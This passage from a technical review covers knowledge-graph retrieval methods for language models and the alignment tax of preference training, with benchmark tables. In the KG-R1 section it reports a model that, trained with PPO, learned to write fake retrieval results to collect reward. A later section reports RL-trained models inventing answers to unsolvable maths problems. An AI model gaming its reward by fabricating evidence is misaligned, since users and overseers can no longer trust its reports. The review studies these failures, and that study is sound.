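Embeddings helped in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain, for Mistral on Wikidata, is probably due more to a poorly trained baseline than to the embeddings, since the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored far below one with 1.1 billion parameters. The gains were modest on Mintaka, which includes multi-hop and comparison questions.

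The ownership data come from a large European central bank, and the task is to find out who ultimately controls a company. Nishat and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that confused a parent company with a subsidiary of almost the same name. Embeddings can keep such entities apart, but each question came with the correct entity attached, so the experiment did not test entity linking. Unlike retrieved triples, embeddings also leave no readable record of the facts behind an answer.

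### Preference pairs for relations, rewriting and queries

*The Role of Exploration Modules in Small Language Models* (Cheng, Chew and Chen) found that small models' difficulty in exploring a graph often limits their accuracy, and proposed giving the exploration to a separate, simpler component. Preference training is another remedy.

Um, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *RPO-RAG*, train a small model to prefer the right next relation. For each training question, a program lists the shortest paths from the question's entity to the known answer, groups them by meaning, and keeps the group closest to the question. Relations from that group become the chosen answers, and relations from the other groups the rejected ones. Two paths, for example, lead from Marie Curie through Warsaw to Poland, one by "capital of" and one by "located in". Both reach the right country, but "capital of" fits the question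 better. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(W^+ \log \pi_\theta(r^+ \mid x) - W^- \log \pi_\theta(r^- \mid x) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the question and the path so far, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the chosen and rejected relations, and $\gamma$ is a margin. The weights $W^+$ and $W^-$ are larger for relations whose labels are more certain, and they also correct for length. Unlike DPO, this loss has no reference model.

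The labels depend on text similarity and are noisy. In the training data for CWQ, only 39.2% of the relations matched those in the reference queries, though this was better than the 31.5% in the dataset used in earlier work. Starting from shortest paths can also exclude the path that fits the question. If the graph contained (Marie Curie, citizen of, Poland), that one-hop path would displace both two-hop paths, and the model would learn to use citizenship to answer a question about birthplace.

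The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 89.9% on WebQSP and 72.3% on CWQ. A 1-billion-parameter version reached 82.3% and 60.3%, compared with 50.2% and 14.3% for the same model without a graph. Preference training was only part of the reason. Um and colleagues also group the retrieved paths in the prompt by the answer they support, and removing either part from a version based on Llama 2 7B lowered its scores by a similar amount:

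| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.3% | 68.1% |
| Without preference training on relations | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| Without grouping paths by answer | 80.3% | 58.6% |

Preference pairs can also improve the step that turns triples into text. *CoTKR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains a rewriter that alternates between reasoning steps and the facts each step needs. The rewriter produces several texts from the same triples, another model answers the question from each text, and ChatGPT grades the answers. The text that led to the better answer becomes the chosen example for DPO. For instance, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the capital of Poland" would be chosen over a paragraph about her career that mentions Warsaw in passing. Wu and colleagues report that their rewriter helped answering models more than earlier rewriting methods did.

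These labels reward useful text even when it is not faithful to the graph. If the triple about Poland were missing and the rewriter supplied the country from memory, the answer would be right and the text with the invented link would be marked as chosen. If that memory were wrong, filling the gap this way would put an error into the prompt that looks like a graph fact.

A model can instead translate the question into a formal query for a database to run. For the Curie question, the query selects a country whose capital is the city where she was born. The answer comes directly from the graph, but one wrong relation can make the query return nothing. *PO-KGQA* (Agarwal, Singh and Bedathur, 2026) uses preference optimization to teach small models to avoid faulty queries when there is little training data. On complex benchmarks such as KQA Pro, it beat other alignment fine-tuning methods by about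 9% on average.

### KG-R1: an agent trained to query the graph

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces KG-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train a single 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to explore the graph, alternating between short reasoning and queries. Its four kinds of query list the relations into or out of an entity, or the entities at either end of a relation. For the Curie question, the model could look up Curie's relations, follow "born in" to Warsaw, look up Warsaw's relations and follow "capital of" to Poland. Those four queries and the final answer would use all five turns it is allowed.

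Training uses a version of GRPO with 16 attempts at each question. The model earns reward at each turn for a well-formed response and a valid query. At the end, it earns more if its answer is correct and if a correct answer appeared in what it retrieved. Removing the per-turn rewards lowered accuracy on WebQSP from 82.8% to 69.3%. With PPO in place of GRPO, accuracy fell to 59.6%, and the model learned to write fake retrieval results in the expected format to collect the reward.

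The table compares KG-R1 with systems built on a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters. ReKnoS, like ToG, works through prompts alone. The token counts are averages per question on WebQSP:

| System | WebQSP | CWQ | Tokens written | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 81.7% | 48.9% | 254 | 961 |
| ToG | 75.7% | 39.8% | 996 | 6,832 |
| ReKnoS | 84.7% | 65.6% | 592 | 2,796 |
| KG-R1 | 82.8% | 65.3% | 309 | 3,237 |

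A 3-billion-parameter model thus came close to the best result from one almost 80 times its size, although only KG-R1 had trained on these datasets by reinforcement learning. The comparison may understate RoG's performance because it pairs RoG's planner with a Qwen model. The original version scored 62.6% on CWQ in the results that Luo and colleagues list. KG-R1 saves tokens in what it writes, but it uses more in total than RoG and ReKnoS because it has to read the results of every query. However, each token takes far less computation to process in a small model.

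KG-R1 also appears to rely partly on memory. On CWQ it answered 65.3% of questions correctly, but the retrieved entities included a correct answer for only 52.1%. So for at least 13% of questions, it answered correctly without getting the answer from the graph. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the two measures match names, but a score on this kind of test doesn't show how often the model used the graph.

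To test transfer, the researchers trained KG-R1 on WebQSP and then replaced the graph without further training. Two of the four new datasets still use Freebase, and two use Wikidata. The table includes Plan-on-Graph (PoG), a prompt-based system that revises its search plan as it goes, again with the 235-billion-parameter model:

| Dataset | Graph | RoG | PoG | KG-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Freebase | 18.9% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
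| GrailQA | Freebase | 18.1% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| T-REx | Wikidata | 37.3% | 78.8% | 83.4% |
| QALD-10en | Wikidata | 37.5% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

The paper reports an average of 77.5% for KG-R1 and 76.0% for PoG, but that average weights every question equally, and T-REx dominates it. Weighting every dataset equally puts PoG ahead, 69.3% to 65.8%. KG-R1 did learn a way of searching that works on a new graph, since its simple queries don't depend on particular relation names. RoG's plans do depend on them, and RoG did hardly better than the same large model without a graph.

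### Conflicts between supplied facts and memory

Even when retrieval succeeds, the model may ignore the retrieved information. *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranks the sources a model should follow when they conflict. Information in the user's instruction comes first, then the supplied context, then the model's parametric knowledge. "Preference" here means priority among sources, and the training uses SFT without preference pairs.

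They used GPT-4o to write about 7,400 training examples from Wikipedia passages and chains of two to four Wikidata triples. Some examples change a fact in the question. For example, the question might be which country's capital would be Curie's birthplace if she had been born in Lima, with passages that give her birthplace as Warsaw. The right answer is Peru. Other examples pair ordinary factual questions that several models had answered wrongly from memory with passages that contain the right answer.

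Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on these examples together with 52,000 general instructions, and compared it with the same model trained on the general instructions alone. The scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer:

| Test | General instructions only | With the new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions with changed facts | 28.4 | 89.4 |
| Hypothetical questions, relevant passages only | 68.0 | 80.5 |
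| Hypothetical questions, irrelevant passages added | 50.7 | 77.9 |

GPT-4o scored 86.5 on the multi-hop questions without special training, and 93.4 when the prompt stated the order of priority. Such a prompt did not improve Mistral's score.

Getting the model to abandon a mistaken memory was harder. When it had answered a biomedical question wrongly from memory and then received a passage with the right answer, it corrected itself 61% of the time after training, up from 41% before. On questions from school textbooks, the share rose from 24% to 46%.

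The experiments assume that the supplied context is correct, and did not test false retrieved facts. A model that follows this order faithfully would repeat an error in the graph even if it knew better. Whether that is a good trade depends on how reliable each source is for the fact in question. Suppose the graph is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the model's. Leaving aside cases where both are wrong, the chance that the graph is right when the two disagree is

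$$\frac{g(1-m)}{g(1-m) + m(1-g)}$$

where $g$ is the graph's accuracy and $m$ is the model's. For an obscure fact that the model gets right 60% of the time, the result is 93%, so the model should defer. For a famous fact that it gets right 99% of the time, the result is 16%, and the disagreement is probably the graph's mistake. A fixed order of priority can't make this distinction.

KnowPAT trains a model to use triples more selectively, but it targets irrelevant facts rather than false ones. *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also targets irrelevant rather than false information, though it retrieves documents instead of triples. It checks each paragraph of a model's reasoning as the model writes it. DPO trains the checker to make small corrections where the documents reveal an error, and to change nothing if the paragraph is right or the documents are irrelevant. A relevant document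 with a false statement could still lead the checker to replace a correct fact with a wrong one.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Many of the reference answers behind these scores are wrong. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked more than 1,000 question–answer pairs from 16 graph benchmarks and found 57% correct on average. The figure was 52% for WebQSP and 49% for CWQ, the two most widely used benchmarks, and 67% for KQA Pro, although the KQA Pro estimate is based on 60 questions and could easily be off by ten points.

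Some reference answers in WebQSP are wrong or outdated. The dataset gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Other questions are too vague to answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living, or have only some of their correct answers listed. Under exact matching, a model that answers "Australian dollar" also gets no credit if the reference is "AUD".

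If the sample is representative, a system that scores 92.6% on WebQSP must match the reference on at least 40% of questions whose entries the auditors judged faulty. Some of those matches are legitimate, because an incomplete answer list can still contain a correct answer. But a model trained on the same dataset can learn its mistakes, so small differences between high scores mean little.

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions based on Wikidata. GPT-4.1 wrote each question together with a formal query, and they kept the question only if running the query returned the stated answer. In a manual check of 300 questions, 96% were correct. The scores below also give credit for answers that GPT-4o-mini judged equivalent to the reference:

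| Facts supplied | GPT-4o | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 12.3% |
| Retrieved by RoG | – | 27.3% |
| Retrieved by GCR | 59.0% | – |
| Retrieved by ToG | 59.9% | – |
| Retrieved by PoG | 60.2% | – |
| Exactly the facts needed | 84.9% | 73.8% |

When given the right facts, the small, older Llama model scored higher than GPT-4o did with any of the retrieval systems. GPT-4.1 scored 57.0% without a graph, so switching from GPT-4o to this slightly newer model brought over half the average gain from adding retrieval to GPT-4o. The last row is an upper limit because the models were given only the minimal set of triples. GPT-4o still missed 15% of the questions under those conditions.

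### Text retrieval and practical use

It is less clear whether a graph works better than ordinary documents. Luo and colleagues tested one-shot methods that use standard text search, but applied them to graph paths written out as sentences. The methods' lower scores show that text search is a weak way to find paths, but don't show whether documents are a worse source. The same comparison lists 71.3% on WebQSP for EWEK-QA, which combines web pages with a graph, and 85.7% for RoG, but the systems differ in much besides their sources. WebQSP also favours graphs, because its reference answers come from Freebase. A fair test would give the same model the same facts in both forms, and include questions whose answers are missing from the graph.

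The experiments also provide little evidence of how deployed systems perform in 2026. The test closest to a working application used the central bank's ownership data, but Nishat and colleagues ran it on an anonymised sample, with questions generated from templates. Speed need not be an obstacle, since RPO-RAG with Llama 3.1 8B took 1.2 seconds per question on a consumer graphics card and KG-R1 took 6.4 seconds on a data-centre one. However, those times are for benchmark questions whose starting entities are already known, and a deployed system would also have to link the names that users type to entities in the graph.

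## How preference training affects knowledge from pretraining

Preference training changes a model's weights, unlike looking facts up in a knowledge graph, and can lower its scores on some tests. The largest measured losses are in reading comprehension, translation, mathematics and following exact instructions. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge have mostly changed by about three points or less, and some have gone up. Several experiments point to poor retrieval of stored facts or overfitting, more than to erased facts, as the cause of lower scores, though a lower score alone does not show which occurred.

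### Measuring the alignment tax

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measure the tax and what it buys with two differences:

$$F = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta), \qquad R = A(\pi_\theta) - A(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$C$ is a model's average score on a set of benchmarks, so $F$ is the alignment tax. $A$ is preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the chosen answer a higher log-probability than the rejected one, and $R$ is the gain in it. Here are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after DPO on about 44,000 pairs that mark the more helpful of two answers:

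| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.78 | 66.22 | −2.56 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.62 | 81.57 | −2.05 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 80.55 | 70.68 | −9.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.46 | 62.80 | −3.66 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 84.91 | 76.27 | −8.64 |
| Average | 76.86 | 71.51 | −5.35 |

Preference accuracy rose 3.76 points, from 61.64% to 65.40%, while the average test score fell 5.35 points (the alignment tax). IFEval and GSM8K account for 69% of the fall. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge alone, the tax would have been 2.3 points. The size of the tax therefore depends heavily on which tests are averaged, and a large tax doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost much knowledge.

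Preference accuracy compares the log-probabilities of whole answers. Every extra token lowers the total, so the measure tends to favour shorter answers. On pairs about harmlessness, the untrained Llama scored 45.25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Preference accuracy can also rise while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as in the DPO example with Warsaw and Paris.

Papers also differ in the model they compare against. Some use the pretrained model, and others use the SFT model or, like Kim and colleagues, a finished chat model, so their alignment taxes are not directly comparable.

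### InstructGPT and mixing in pretraining text

The tax became widely known through InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Plain RLHF with PPO, however, had lowered scores on several public benchmarks. These are results for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt:

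| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading, F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column is the remedy. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text by adding a term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

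$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

with $\gamma = 27.8$. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated, which doubled the training time. The whole RLHF stage still took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The remedy worked less well without examples in the prompt, where DROP fell from 27.53 to 13.08 under RLHF and recovered only to 15.23. When the developers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 slipped slightly below GPT-3's again, even with the pretraining text.

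A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. Raising the coefficient to 100 times its default on the same small model sharply reduced the reward, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. This is likely because the penalty limits drift only on the training prompts, which here came from customers and labellers.

These benchmarks hardly test parametric knowledge. SQuADv2 and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer, and translation depends more on vocabulary than on facts about the world. TruthfulQA does test such facts, and RLHF raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 25.1% to 75.2%. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF gave a share of 68.9%, perhaps because web text repeats the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

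### Accuracy and calibration in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, and the report concludes that exam performance comes mainly from pretraining. OpenAI may have had to work to prevent a drop, since *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company as saying that RLHF degrades exam performance "without active effort".

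Post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, but the final model was much less calibrated.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it gave each answer a probability of 70%, a user would know to expect about 30 errors. If training raises those probabilities to 95% without changing accuracy, the user would expect only about 5. This overconfidence also makes it harder for the model to abstain when it should, because that depends on identifying doubtful answers.

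*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction tuning and RLHF still harm calibration, even when they improve accuracy. Its evidence is OpenAI's result, so it does not show how large the effect is in current models. As a partial explanation, it notes that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

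### Averaging the weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied how the alignment tax grows during training and which remedies limit it. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat transcripts, then repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt and trained it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept declining, while scores on common-sense and science questions rose at first and fell only later. Of the three, these questions come closest to testing knowledge, so the result suggests that moderate training can make stored facts easier to use before further training does harm.

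The researchers tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, restricting training to a small set of added weights, and penalising changes to the model's outputs. All of these reduced the tax, and all of them also reduced the reward. Nearly every one gave a worse trade-off than simply averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

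If RLHF moves a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 0.50. Developers can try different values of $\alpha$ without further training.

Lin and colleagues argue from a simplified model that averaging two networks helps where their tasks rely on similar features, because the blend can draw on both versions of those features. Early layers, which handle basic features such as word meanings, should therefore benefit most. In their tests, averaging only the early layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They then chose a separate $\alpha$ for each block of layers, which improved the trade-off further on OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B.

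They also tested replay, which mixes pretraining text into RLHF training. Replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. They note that this text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. InstructGPT got good results with replay, but it used a larger model and a different RLHF algorithm, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

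### Doubts that forgetting is the main cause

The remedies so far are based on the assumption that training makes the model forget. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption for instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions and answers without preference pairs. They trained Llama-2-7B on increasing amounts of Tülu-V2-mix, which has about 326,000 examples. Scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose at first and then fell as the amount of data increased.

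They tested two common explanations for the decline, poor examples and forgetting. The scores still declined when they kept only examples above a quality threshold. Replaying pretraining data should reduce forgetting, so they also mixed in an equal amount of text from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of Llama's pretraining data, but the decline remained. They concluded that probably neither was the main cause.

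They hypothesize that the model gradually stops learning to follow instructions and starts learning quirks of the dataset. They split the data into ten parts and trained on nine of them, one after another. After each part, they divided the fall in training loss by the fall in loss on the tenth, unseen part. The ratio was about 1 at first, so what the model learned also applied to unseen examples. By the end it was nearly 20, and much of the late improvement was on rare words and symbols.

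To cancel out these quirks, they split the data at random into four parts, trained a separate model on each, and averaged the four sets of weights. The total amount of training stays the same. MMLU scores for three pretrained models were:

| Model | Pretrained | Ordinary SFT | Split and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.96 | 49.74 | 50.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.56 | 62.01 | 62.63 |
| Baichuan-2-7B | 54.33 | 52.18 | 53.92 |

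Llama-2 ended almost four points above its pretrained version, so its score fell only from its best during training. Baichuan-2 lost about two points overall, and averaging recovered most of them.

The replay test is weaker evidence against forgetting than it looks. A few hundred thousand passages contain very few of the facts that MMLU tests, so replay could preserve general language ability while the model still forgot individual facts. The success of averaging also doesn't prove the hypothesis about quirks. Combining the four models' predictions instead of their weights gave almost the same MMLU score (50.39), which would be expected if averaging only cancelled random errors. The experiments show that more training on the same kind of data can lower a knowledge score, and that neither cleaner data nor a modest amount of replay reliably prevents this.

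### Reasoning models and the recall of stored facts

If poor retrieval can lower a model's score, some kinds of training should raise the score without adding facts. Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of released models, each with an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version trained to work through a problem before answering. This compares two kinds of later training and does not directly measure how far either version is from the pretrained model.

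PopQA tests recall of facts about entities, many of them obscure. MedConceptsQA is a multiple-choice test of what medical codes mean. For example, code 57.95 means replacing an indwelling urinary catheter. A model that can't recall this directly might still choose the right answer by remembering that codes from 57.0 to 57.99 cover bladder operations. A third, smaller test covered patent codes.

The researchers asked each question directly and also with a structured prompt, which told the model to recall related facts or the relevant part of the code hierarchy first. The table shows percentages correct for three of the pairs:

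| Pair and test | Instruction-tuned, direct | Reasoning, direct | Instruction-tuned, structured | Reasoning, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, medical codes | 54.1 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, PopQA | 43.0 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5, medical codes | 69.9 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5, PopQA | 50.7 | 59.7 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical codes | 37.9 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
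| Qwen2.5-32B, PopQA | 25.2 | 38.6 | 31.0 | 37.5 |

The reasoning versions did better than the instruction-tuned versions on direct questions in all six rows. The structured prompt closed much of the gap. It cut the share of medical questions that the instruction-tuned Kimi-K2.5 got wrong in all three attempts from 29% to 6%. Since the prompt contained no answers, the instruction-tuned models must have stored many of the facts they had failed to give. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that reasoning recovers many facts a model has stored but doesn't recall directly.

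Whether reasoning helped depended on how far the model had to search. In one test, models had to name the nearest category that two patent codes share and recall the path to it. On the shortest paths, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 for recall on a scale from 0 to 1, while R1, the reasoning model, scored 0.725. R1 did better on paths of four or more links. The test had only 20 questions at each length, but a larger test on DBpedia's hierarchy of classes showed a similar pattern.

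Released models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They used a public text collection to estimate how often each PopQA subject appears near its answer in pretraining data. For training, they took 731 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong in all three attempts and whose subject and answer never appeared together. For testing, they took 208 questions that the model also got wrong all three times, but whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. The two sets shared no relations. The training questions were about things like directors and authors, and the test questions were about composers, parents and capitals.

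| Training on the 731 questions | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| SFT on the given answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, collected once | 2.40% |
| The same, with answers collected afresh for each batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO on answers collected once | 3.37% |
| GRPO with fresh answers before every update | 10.1% |

Since none of the test facts appeared in the training questions, the improvement is good evidence of better retrieval. The improvement came mainly from repeatedly training on answers from the current model. GRPO also makes below-average answers less likely, but this added almost nothing.

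The effect is small, however. GRPO recovered 21 of the 208 facts, and nobody knows how many of the other 187 the model had stored. The reward also gave full credit for any response that contained an accepted answer, so training could have encouraged the model to name several candidate answers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the internal states of Qwen2.5-32B with those of its later versions as the models read 100 questions about medical codes and 100 statements giving the answers. Later training had changed the states for questions more than those for statements. They interpret this as a sign that training added new ways of processing questions but left the facts unchanged. For the instruction-tuned version the difference was tiny, with average similarities to the pretrained model of 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. Each statement also contains its own answer, so similar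 internal states don't show that the model could still produce that answer without seeing it.

### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2025 found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, the two methods reached similar performance on a new task, but reinforcement learning consistently did less damage to earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, forgetting followed the same curve against this divergence for both methods, so it depended on how far the model had moved from the original, regardless of the method used.

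An invented example shows why SFT can move a model further. Suppose a model is asked for Marie Curie's birthplace, and the SFT data always use a wording that the model rarely chooses:

| Answer | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| The Polish capital | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Paris | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the original | – | 0.51 | 2.30 |

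Both trained models always answer correctly. Reinforcement learning only removed the wrong answer and kept the right answers in the same proportions to each other, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also replaced the model's usual wording. SFT on answers in the model's own style would change the model less, so the effect depends on the training answers as well as the algorithm.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting under SFT than under reinforcement learning, and explains why this is surprising. SFT minimises a form of KL divergence that pushes the model to cover every answer in the data. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse form, which lets the model concentrate on a few good answers, so one might expect it to abandon old behaviour faster. In a simulation with bell curves, this could happen when the starting distribution had a single peak. When it had several peaks,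 which is probably closer to a real language model, reinforcement learning preserved the old behaviour better.

This may not be a general rule, since InstructGPT's largest model lost about 4 points on SQuADv2 during SFT and another 14 during reinforcement learning. The later studies compare the two methods on the same new task, whereas InstructGPT used SFT first and then reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. The results also don't directly apply to DPO on a fixed dataset, where the model generates no new answers during training.

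### Answers to unanswerable questions

Reinforcement learning can make a model worse at recognising questions it can't answer, even when it preserves what the model knows. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a set of mathematics problems with missing or ambiguous information. One might give a train's travel time but not its speed, then ask how far it went. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%, and the models confidently made up answers instead. Training had rewarded them for solving problems and given them few chances to say that a problem couldn't be solved.

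When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models largely regained the ability to decline them, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. The benchmarks in the alignment tax table above would not have shown that the models had lost this ability, because every question in them has an answer.

### Choosing preference pairs to limit the tax

Kim and colleagues reduce the tax by choosing which pairs to train on. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair three risk scores. The first uses the reference margin, which is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token in the original model:

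$$\Delta p = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

$$s_{\Delta p} = \alpha \max(0, -\Delta p) + (1-\alpha)\max(0, \Delta p)$$

A large positive margin means the model already prefers the chosen answer, so more training teaches little and only pushes the model further in the same direction. A large negative margin means the model strongly prefers the rejected answer, and reversing that preference requires large changes to its weights. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the value used for Llama, a margin of 1 has a risk of 0.75 and a margin of −1 has a risk of 0.25.

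The second score rises with the difference in length between the two answers, because a large gap in length can dominate the DPO margin and hide the difference in quality. The third measures how much vocabulary the pair shares with examples of the general abilities the developers want to keep. BALIGN rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds them with an adjustable weight on the third, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals.

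To test the scores separately, the researchers sorted a dataset by each one, divided it into fifths and trained Llama on each fifth:

| Score used for sorting | Tax, lowest-risk fifth | Tax, highest-risk fifth | Gain, lowest-risk fifth | Gain, highest-risk fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

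The reference margin and the length difference predict the tax, and shared vocabulary predicts how much the model learns. In the main experiment, the researchers trained two models with DPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Each cell gives the tax and then the gain in preference accuracy:

| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
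| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

In all four settings, BALIGN had the lowest tax of the 12 options and a higher gain than the full dataset. Selective DPO, which is based only on the gain, had a gain of 5.64 on Llama's helpfulness pairs but a tax of 5.18.

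Most of BALIGN's reduction in the tax comes from training on less data. A random 5% of the pairs achieved between 58% and 97% of that reduction. The rest is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few programming problems. On the helpfulness pairs, BALIGN's advantage over random selection was 1.23 points for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen. HumanEval contributes 1.10 and 0.61 of those points, which amount to only nine and five of its 164 problems. BALIGN's advantage in preference accuracy is larger and more convincing.

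BALIGN did little to help Qwen retain factual knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score was 73.49 before training on the helpfulness pairs, 73.02 after training on all of them, and 72.89 after BALIGN. Llama scored 68.46 after BALIGN and 66.22 after training on the full dataset, but training on a random 5% of the data did almost as well as BALIGN, at 68.22.

The first risk score may also be a poor fit for factual preference pairs. If a model gives Paris a much higher probability than Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, a pair that labels Warsaw as the preferred answer has a large negative margin. BALIGN is then more likely to discard that pair, even though training on it could correct the mistake.

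In *CONGRAD*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use another filter, which discards preference pairs whose weight updates conflict with those for other languages. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B in ten languages and report better answers with minimal alignment tax. They started from only 1,000 prompts, so the small amount of training may also partly explain the minimal tax.

### What the remedies cost

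| Remedy | Extra work | What the developer may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in pretraining text | Doubled RLHF training time for InstructGPT | Some of the gain in truthfulness |
| Weight averaging | Testing several blends, with no further training | Some reward |
| A stronger KL penalty | Little, if training already uses a reference model | Reward, or progress on the new task |
| Selecting pairs with BALIGN | One pass of the reference model over every pair, then far less training | Pairs that correct firm mistakes |
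| Reinforcement learning in place of SFT | Generating and scoring answers throughout training | Tasks for which no reliable scorer exists |

Combining remedies can work better than using one. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, with a KL penalty and replay of text resembling the pretraining data. With a light penalty, the model learned the new task as well as under standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. A penalty ten times heavier almost eliminated forgetting but slowed learning slightly. The KL penalty worked better here than in InstructGPT, though the paper tested SFT on new tasks, not RLHF.

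Weight averaging is the easiest remedy to try on an existing model because it needs only the weights from before and after preference training. Moving the weights halfway back to their old values may restore a lost fact, but it may also bring back an error that the preference data had corrected, so developers need to test the averaged model for both.

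## How training on graph facts affects other knowledge

Training a model on facts from a knowledge graph can make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. In controlled experiments, most of the damage comes from facts that are new to the model, and the damage grows as the model learns them. Training only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, reduces the damage only slightly. However, some of the largest reported losses are probably failures to answer in the expected format rather than lost knowledge.

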